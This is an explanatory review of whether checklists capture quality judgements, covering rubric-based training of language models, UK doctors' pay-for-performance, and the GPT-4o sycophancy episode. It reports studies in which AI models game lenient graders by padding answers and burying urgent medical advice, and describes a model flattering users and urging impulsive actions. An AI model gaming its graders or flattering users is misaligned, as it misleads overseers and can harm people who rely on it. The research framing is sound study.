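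If readers in general like an unexpected detail or a strong voice, a model trained on other people's choices can help Ines with her speech even if she can't describe those qualities. However, the model can't determine whether she is an exception. Her own list might also do better than the study suggests, because she can include preferences that average out across many people, such as avoiding the subject of her parents' marriage.

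### Lecturers who judge first

Teachers have argued for much longer about whether stated criteria can capture a judgement. Analytic marking gives separate marks for set criteria and combines them, while holistic marking starts from an overall verdict. Universities often publish criteria to show students how lecturers reach a grade. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, objected that a fixed list can't include everything an expert notices, and that a simple rule for combining marks can't reproduce how criteria overlap and affect each other. He also pointed out that marking each criterion takes subjective judgement, so splitting a judgement into parts does not make it objective.

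Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while grading two pieces of written work each. In almost every case, the lecturer reached an overall view of the grade, and none marked separate elements and then combined the marks. Seven mentioned criteria while marking, but mostly after forming a view. One had been thinking of an essay as an upper second, wondered whether it deserved a first, and only then turned to the faculty's grid.

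Four lecturers had no written criteria to hand, and two others had them but did not use them to decide a grade. Of the six who used them, five worked in teacher training, perhaps because schools emphasize criteria so heavily. Lecturers who consulted criteria partway through an essay tended to check whether something was present rather than how good it was. A grader checking a speech for "a specific story about her father" could likewise give a dull story full credit.

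Two-thirds of the lecturers also compared the work with that of other students. After reading a worse essay, one decided he had marked the first too low. Published criteria are supposed to prevent such comparisons, but Bloxham and colleagues argue that words like "good" mean little until a marker has seen other work. Similarly, Ines might find a draft "warm" enough until she reads another.

The study is small, and its volunteers mostly taught humanities and education. Thinking aloud can itself change how people judge, although research on school examiners found little effect on grades. The study recorded how lecturers reached grades but didn't assess whether the grades were good. Bloxham and colleagues don't think the lecturers used criteria cynically, and they consider criteria useful for settling the exact mark and keeping markers consistent.

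These observations are compatible with the success of criteria in CreativePreferences, because a list can predict a verdict even if nobody used the list to reach it. Goldberg's weighted sums, for example, predicted diagnoses that clinicians made in their own way. A checklist that Ines uses only to explain her choice could likewise help predict her next one.

AI graders can also judge a text as a whole, without criteria, and neither method is always more accurate. Spangher and colleagues asked their grader directly whether each text would succeed. For stories, its answers had an AUC of 0.607, compared with 0.669 for the criteria in the same test. For highly cited papers, its answers reached 0.835 and the criteria 0.724, though the grader may have memorized some famous papers. An AI model's overall verdict is therefore not reliably better than written criteria, and for Ines's speech it would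 be a guess about what people in general like unless the model also had some evidence about her.

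## What happens when AI models are trained to score well on checklists

Criteria that pick out good texts from an existing set may work less well as a training target. Experiments since 2025 show that training on checklists can improve small models on many tests, but also that checklist scores can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

### Improvements on standard tests

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of feedback. The simplest was a 1-to-10 rating from an AI grader that saw no rubric. Compared with a model trained on those ratings, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The second gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key and a model can't do well on it by impressing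 a grader. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also graded the model's answers during training.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist an AI model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
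| The physicians' checklist | 34.8% |
| A checklist an AI model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' checklists were no better for training than checklists an AI model wrote from good reference answers. This is encouraging for medicine, where such answers exist. Nobody has a reference answer for Ines's speech, so an AI model would have to write her checklist without one.

The main alternative to a checklist is a reward model, an AI model that learns from many past choices to predict which of two responses is better. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared the two using 130,000 real requests that people had made to chatbots. Their method had four steps:

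1. Small models write responses of varying quality to a request.
2. A larger model lists the ways in which such responses could fail, turns them into yes/no questions, and gives each a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The larger model scores two new responses on every question, averaging 25 attempts at each score. Programs help with anything a computer can check, such as how often a letter appears.
4. Training makes the small model more likely to write the higher-scoring response and less likely to write the other.

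Training on checklists was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests whether responses meet the requirements in a request, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with two leading reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5, but both made the model slightly worse at following precise formatting instructions. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of the reward models beat the checklists by a wide margin. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because checklists gave more consistent improvements but not always larger ones. Three of the five benchmarks also test whether a response obeys constraints the user stated, so they provide little evidence about wants the user left out.

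Early in the project, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues could write a criterion against this only after someone had noticed it. They fixed the fault by adding an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, which required a response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the tone of the situation.

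### When the grader is too generous

A checklist score can be misleading because the grader makes mistakes or because the checklist leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two causes.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's had to come from grading. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger one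 agreed on 92% in both fields.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which the grader had just begun to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is a criterion's weight, $N_i$ is 1 if the grader newly gives credit for it, and $J_i$ is 1 if the whole panel says the response doesn't meet it. For example, if the grader newly gives credit for three criteria worth 3, 3 and 4 points, and the whole panel says the response doesn't meet the 4-point criterion, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

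With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the model was not actually meeting most of the criteria it newly got credit for. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak grader as the original, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models.

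The wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups of similar size, which would look like this on a checklist for Ines:

- The speech meets part of a criterion. It tells a story about her father but doesn't explain what the story meant to her, although the criterion asks for both.
- The grader reads something into the text. It counts "how lovely to see you all" as thanking the guests.
- The speech is only on the right topic. It praises the sacrifices fathers make, and the grader accepts this as a specific story about hers.

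These errors matter, but training with either grader still improved the medical model's score on HealthBench, as graded by GPT-4.1. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric, and it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. The weak grader's score kept rising until the end of training or very nearly, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But the likelihood tracks only how well the answers meet the rubric, so it can't be used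 to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

In the same test, putting the rubric in the original medical model's instructions raised the panel's score from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak grader never raised it above 0.38. Many of the criteria state a fact that the answer should contain, so showing them to the model gives away much of the answer. Still, if Ines knows what she wants well enough to write it down, putting the list in her request is probably more useful than training a model on it.

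### Correct marks for worse answers

A stronger grader did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained using this grader on 500 questions. The three panel members judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

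The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, which were not used in training.

| Quality | Training-type questions: original | Trained | HealthBench questions: original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
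| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness improved, while correctness, relevance and especially conciseness got worse. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes. On HealthBench, the overall decline was about a quarter as large. Leaving out ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the original in 407 of 718 HealthBench comparisons (57%). The reversal is clear on the rubrics used for training, but its size depends a lot on the questions.

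The judges without a rubric also had stated criteria, so their judgements were not purely holistic. They had to rate five named qualities before giving an overall score, and two of these, conciseness and relevance, count against long answers. They were also told to pay special attention to errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that ranking, but the instruction makes a preference for the shorter original less surprising. A patient who wants to read everything might weigh the same qualities differently.

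The loss of accuracy is harder to explain as a matter of taste. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones. Much of the increase in false claims seems to come from the greater number of claims overall, since meeting more of the criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. A longer answer can therefore contain both more useful facts and more errors.

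### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues think the reversal comes from what the rubrics reward. They had an AI model sort 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence criteria, such as stating a fact or listing three symptoms. Another 8.6% was on absence criteria, such as making no false claims, and 1.1% fit neither group.

A rubric's author would naturally write more presence criteria, because she can list the facts a good answer should mention but not all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. A model may gain a point by adding another fact, and it rarely loses one for adding an unnecessary paragraph. The easiest gains can be trivial. For example, the share of safety disclaimers that the model included, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 26% to 60%. The share of all presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence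 criteria met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. When the trained model met more presence criteria on a question, its answer also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria had no such link with length. But training changed all of these things at once, so the model may have learned to write at length for some other reason, and long answers happened to mention more of the listed facts. Testing the explanation would require training two models on the same questions with different shares of presence and absence criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not do. They also trained only one model in each condition, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The reversal was smaller with HealthBench's rubrics, which have 22.5%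 of their weight on absence criteria. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different questions and human-written rubrics.

### Requirements that have to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes much of the damage to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets minor points make up for a serious omission.

The study trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness was the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer gets the important decision right for the user, for instance by making an emergency referral clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and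 failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

The researchers saw this incentive before training anything. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from just rewording an answer.

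Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. An AI model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. An answer that triggers this clause, for example by delaying urgent care, gets none of the group's points, whatever else it contains.

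| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with the maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with one added criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
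| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, with the added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Shorter answers barely helped. This is good evidence that how criteria are combined matters, because the researchers changed the method and kept the criteria the same. But adding one criterion to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping. The researchers discount this result because the new criterion nearly matches what the test measures. That is a fair reason not to treat the addition as a general remedy, but the result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that important criteria were missing. The missing criteria and the way the criteria were combined probably both contributed to the loss.

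Asking the grader to read the whole list and give one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results this way. A list may therefore be more useful as a guide to an overall judgement than as a set of points to add up.

Awarding points only when every requirement in a group is met suits emergencies better than speeches. Suppose Ines's checklist groups the story with the avoidance of age jokes, and the time limit with the thanks, and gives each group six points. Draft A scores 0.5 because it meets the time limit and thanks the guests. Draft B, which she prefers, scores zero because it misses one requirement in each group. Grouping helps only if the person concerned sees no value in meeting some of a group's requirements without the rest.

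None of the trained versions in the table matched the original model's appropriateness, but milder optimisation came closer. With a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping nearly half of its gain in coverage while losing only six points of appropriateness. This is the kind of compromise one would expect from Goldilocks' law.

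An even simpler method did better in medicine. The researchers trained a model to imitate existing answers, choosing from each set of six the one that scored highest on a rubric. The model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing the best of six optimises only mildly for the rubric, which may have helped. The answers may also have come from a better writer, which would make them worth copying whatever the rubric. This training also lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1 to 36.0.

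### Different results outside medicine

The same study trained models for science, general dialogue and writing. On four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, ordinary rubric training lowered scores by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised them by 16 in writing. Two AI judges also compared the trained and original models' answers without seeing a rubric. This is how often they preferred the original, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts:

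| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model, and GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, and the two judges seem to have weighed that trade-off differently. An experiment with only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion, but which conclusion would have depended on the judge. People could well differ over the same trade-off, which is a reason not to treat any judge without a rubric as a substitute for the user.

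Both judges preferred the rubric-trained writer almost every time. That looks like good news for Ines, but AI judges may have tastes in writing that many readers don't share. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves open why writing improved when the other fields got worse.

### Training on a changing part of the list

A model can learn a trick that satisfies the same criterion on thousands of questions. For example, if many rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, a model may start every answer with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less rewarding by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Each step still uses the same criteria for all responses to a question, so their scores remain comparable.

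Researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked progress on separate tests with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% on difficult HealthBench questions and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, the score from Claude fell more than 20 points from its peak. Late in training, the science answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the maximum length.

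Leaving out about half of the criteria helped, as these scores from the stronger grader show:

| Test | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Half of the criteria at a time | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | Half of the criteria at a time | 69.8% | 57.4% |

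Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than continuing with dropout, though developers need a second, trustworthy grader to know when training has peaked. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a model's responses from one another. It did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it gave more weight to the criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

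The stronger grader in this experiment also marked answers against rubrics, so the results show that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but not that it protects qualities missing from the list. For example, leaving out half the criteria at random doesn't add a missing criterion for whether a speech sounds like Ines.

### Rubrics that favour expert writing

Researchers at Meta tested whether AI judges can recognise good writing. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed a section from published computer-science papers and had AI models write replacements of about the same length. AI judges preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The replacements scored higher every time under a rubric that GPT-5.6 wrote in the usual way. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose and to penalise experts' deliberate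 omissions.

Some replacements may be better than the published originals, but a perfect record against experts is suspicious. It also weakens the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that writing improved, because the only evidence for that came from AI judges.

Meta's method uses expert writing to correct the rubrics. The researchers collect passages by experts, generate AI alternatives, and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher. They then train a model on the resulting rubrics and look for weaknesses in its writing. In a preliminary check with sections from 13 papers, human writing in the papers held back for testing initially scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the AI alternatives. After seven rounds of revision, it scored 2.76 points higher.

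The trained model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 9.6 for papers on Meta's new rubrics, nearly matching the human papers, whose score was set at 10. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. The rubrics came from the same project as the training, so these scores are weaker evidence than readers' choices would be.

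Meta collected only 38 of those. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model's 19 times. Results this lopsided are unlikely to be luck. They show that the method improved this model, but not that it wrote as well as the experts or better than other leading models.

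The 18 judgements are also the closest these studies come to Ines's situation, because people were judging text written on their behalf about something they knew well. Unlike Ines, they had built the system they were testing, and they were judging academic prose, where colleagues share many standards. The rubrics came from expert writing in general rather than from each researcher's own preferences. A model trained this way might write a better speech than one trained on ordinary rubrics, but it would be one that experienced speechwriters might write, and Ines might want something plainer.

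Meta has since made training on expert-aligned rubrics part of a wider programme to improve how AI research agents work with people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme.

### Whether users would notice

None of these training experiments asked the people who wrote the requests whether they preferred the trained model's answers. The 130,000 requests that Viswanathan and colleagues used came from real conversations, but AI models wrote the checklists and graded the responses. Yang and colleagues state that they collected no data from human subjects. Claims that checklist training makes users more or less satisfied are therefore inferences from AI judges' verdicts.

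Human experts have checked some of those judges, though mostly on narrower questions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, doctors and scientists marked whether answers met individual criteria, and the panel agreed with them about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. This supports the finding that the weak grader gave undeserved credit, but it doesn't validate the panel's preference for the original model's answers, because the experts didn't compare whole answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the main judge agreed with physicians on the appropriateness criteria slightly less well than physicians agreed with one another. It did worst at judging whether an answer's complexity suited the question, which is close to the issue in dispute.

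Newer methods also tend to rely on experts. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that its training signal agrees with human experts more than 95% of the time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model on an AI grader until the model begins to over-optimise, then collect new expert feedback to update the grader. Users could give that feedback instead, but Ines's correction about her father's speech is useful mainly for her, unlike an expert's correction about a diagnosis, which is useful for many patients.

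Users might rate the trained models higher than the AI judges did, since participants in PRISM and *PRISM-X* tended to prefer longer answers. But that preference may not extend to answers as long as those from Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, which wrote nearly 6,000 characters, compared with an average of around 300 in *PRISM-X*. People also may not notice false claims, so a user who likes a long medical answer could still be worse off for following it.

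A direct test would give users two unlabelled answers to each of their own requests, one from the original model and one from the trained model. Users would say which answer they prefer, then say again after they have used the answer. Each person would need to make many requests, because an average preference for the trained model could hide a minority who consistently prefer the original.

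## Checklist targets and satisfaction in organisations and deployed AI products

Governments and employers rewarded people for meeting checklists long before developers trained AI models on them. In some cases, researchers recorded what happened to work outside the list, or asked patients and customers whether they were satisfied. The best-studied example is a British scheme for paying family doctors.

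### Paying doctors by the list

In April 2004 the National Health Service began tying as much as a quarter of family practices' income to a list of about 150 targets, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Roughly half were clinical, such as recording the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. For most of these, a practice earned nothing until it met the target for 40% of the relevant patients, and then earned more as that share rose, up to a maximum.

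Doctors could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable, which gave the list some flexibility. In 2005–6 they excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement targets and 13% from treatment targets. But because doctors made these decisions, the figures don't show how many patients would have chosen to drop a target themselves.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), examined whether doctors neglected work outside the scheme. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 paid activities and 19 unpaid ones. They projected each activity's trend between 2000–1 and 2002–3 forward and compared the projection with later records.

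| Type of activity | Difference from trend in year 1 (percentage points) | Difference from trend in year 3 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, paid | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement, unpaid | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, paid | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unpaid | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities improved significantly faster than before. Some of the largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked. Among stroke patients, the share with an up-to-date smoking record rose from 35% to 86% in two years, although some doctors may have asked before without recording the answer.

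The shortfall in unpaid work fits the economic theory that people paid by results neglect what nobody measures. However, care can improve and still fall below trend. In 2000–1, 27.5% of patients with heart disease had a blood sugar test on record. By 2006–7 the figure was 85.9%, which counts as a shortfall only because the earlier trend pointed to 95.5%. Six of the paid activities were also below their projections by then, so the projections themselves probably explain part of the shortfall, since three years of rapid improvement are a poor guide to the next four. But some unpaid activities fell behind despite having plenty of room to improve. Cholesterol tests for patients with peripheral arterial disease reached 54%, against a projected 64%.

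Doran and colleagues also suggest that the scheme may have drawn attention away from safety, because it mostly rewarded doing recommended things rather than avoiding harmful ones, an imbalance similar to one Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics. But the doctors' figures give little support to the idea that safety lost attention. Six of the unpaid activities involved not prescribing an unsuitable drug. By the third year, only one of the six was significantly below trend, by 0.3 points, and doctors were withholding antibiotics for coughs and similar infections more often than the trend predicted. The bigger shortfalls were in treatments patients should have received, such as drugs for osteoporosis.

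### What patients noticed

Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) collected medical records and patient questionnaires from 42 English practices, twice before the scheme began and twice afterwards. At first, care improved faster for asthma and diabetes but not for heart disease, and by 2007 improvement had slowed for all three. The quality of care that the scheme did not pay for declined for asthma and heart disease.

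Patients reported no significant change in access to care or in how doctors and nurses treated them personally. They did report seeing their usual doctor less often, and this continuity of care did not recover. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* and described the change in continuity as small. But an average may not show which patients lost most. Someone with a sore throat may not mind which doctor she sees, while someone with several long-term illnesses may value a familiar doctor more than anything on the checklist.

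The review also shows that the scheme's advantage faded quickly. The median for 83 paid indicators was 6.1 points above trend after one year, but for the 72 that could be followed for three years, it was only 0.7 points above. Unpaid activities were a median of 1.9 points below trend after three years, but the figures for unpaid activities all come from Doran and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

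Three years after the health service stopped paying for 31 indicators, their recorded quality was a median of 12.8 points below expectation. This is better evidence that payment mattered, because recorded quality had been stable beforehand. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) also had a comparison group, because Scotland dropped the scheme in 2016 and England kept it.

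Recorded quality can still differ from the care given, because doctors who lose a payment may keep giving advice but stop recording it. As evidence of gaming, Ho and colleagues also cite blood pressure readings that counted towards payment, which were systematically lower than readings at other times of year and tended to be right at the target. Health outcomes were mixed. By the third year, preventable hospital admissions for conditions the scheme covered had fallen 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions, though other programmes had the same aim. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with similar countries.

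None of these studies can separate the effect of the list from the effects of the money, the published results and the reminders on doctors' computer screens, because all four were introduced together. Every practice joined at the same time, so nobody knows how the care that the scheme didn't pay for would have changed without it.

Local health commissioners in east London later let 36 practices swap the national scheme for one that promoted more holistic care, and 29 did. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found a small but statistically significant reduction in performance. They measured performance with data from the national scheme, which the practices had just stopped trying to satisfy, so patients may have received worse care, or better care of a kind that the old list didn't count.

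### Call centres and their customers

Sound published studies of checklists in call centres are scarce, although call centres should be a good place to test them, because supervisors mark calls against a list and customers can say whether the call helped. Gallup, which sells customer research, argues that a supervisor can't mark an item such as "Used appropriate tone" on a customer's behalf. In interviews for *Customer satisfaction and service quality measurement in Indian call centres*, managers at four large centres described relying heavily on operational measures and paying little attention to customers' views.

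In a case study by the consultancy COPC Inc., a financial company's own quality process put the share of problems resolved on the first call at 96%, while a customer survey put it at 71%. COPC's redesigned process gave 68%. The case study covers only one company, and COPC was promoting its own work. Similar averages also don't prove that the new process and the customers agreed about the same calls. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still match on about 58% of calls. A matching average may be enough for a manager who wants a monthly total, but the checklist can still count an individual customer's unsolved problem as solved.

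### Students who work to the criteria

Teachers and students can also organise their work around a list of criteria. For *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005) interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education. They concluded that clear criteria had helped more learners stay on their courses and gain qualifications. Tutors used the criteria to coach students, helped them redraft assignments, and asked leading questions while watching trainees at work.

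According to the report, this help made candidates more likely to succeed, "but succeed at what?" Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, concluded that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning. That is an interpretation of interviews and observations. The researchers did not compare these students with others who had vaguer criteria, so the study can't show how much they would otherwise have learned. Carter and Bathmaker (2015) describe a similar concern that engineering students might move on to a degree or job without the proficiency they need.

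Some evidence also favours explicit criteria. Jönsson and Prins, in *Transparency in Assessment*, note research in which criteria improved students' performance and reduced their anxiety. For *Responding to Criticisms of the CASLO Approach (Report C)*, Clarke, Newton and colleagues (2024) talked to 57 people about four English vocational qualifications that require students to meet every listed outcome. Many valued the criteria for making requirements clear and feedback specific. A business student said the feedback told her much more about how to improve than an A-level exam grade alone. However, only six of the 57 were employers or university recruiters, the people best placed to notice skills that the criteria leave out.

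A student who needs a certificate for a promotion may be right to work to the criteria. For a student who wants to become a good hairdresser, that strategy works only as far as the criteria cover good hairdressing, and she may be satisfied with the course before she finds out what it left out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

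OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

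OpenAI's Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The testers had noticed that something was wrong even though they had no criterion for it, much as Ines can tell that a draft isn't "me". OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch.

This launch doesn't show that expert intuition is generally more reliable than measurement. People remember it because it went wrong, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

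The problem went beyond an incomplete list. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Paying more attention to what users approve of probably contributed to the problem, even though it might seem the obvious remedy for criteria that miss what they want. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures showing how much of the harm came from the ratings.

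### Choosing the sycophantic assistant

In a controlled study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used different instructions to create three assistants from GPT-4o. One agreed with users, one was neutral and offered several perspectives, and one challenged users' views.

In one experiment, 500 Americans each described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with three assistants, one of them sycophantic, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. These participants were more likely than the rest to say that the assistant they picked had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

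The choice also differs from what people ask for beforehand. Another 228 participants rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They rated practical advice about equally important from an AI system and from someone close to them, but emotional support and reassurance much less important from AI. A rubric based on those ratings would give little credit for the qualities that most people later preferred. However, the two groups were different people, and some may not have known they would enjoy feeling understood by a chatbot until it happened.

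To look for longer-run effects, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to use one of the assistants for three weeks or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic version felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

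Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the doctors' records. But the 0.19-point difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The people who used an assistant for three weeks had not chosen it, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who prefer a sycophantic assistant would come to regret it.

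### When satisfaction is a poor guide to wants

People can want things that their satisfaction doesn't reflect, because they don't notice them or can't yet judge them. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient may be just as satisfied with an appointment at which nobody measures it. She presumably still wants to avoid a stroke. A checklist item for measuring blood pressure serves that want better than her rating of the appointment does, provided that someone actually takes the measurement and acts on it.

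Choices have a similar weakness because people make them before they know the consequences. Suppose Ines is thinking of not inviting her brother to the birthday dinner. One assistant says this is reasonable, and another asks how he might see it. She prefers the first, but a rubric that rewards considering the other person's view would favour the second. The rubric might be right if she would later regret not considering his view. Or she might have good reasons for not inviting him and find the question tiresome.

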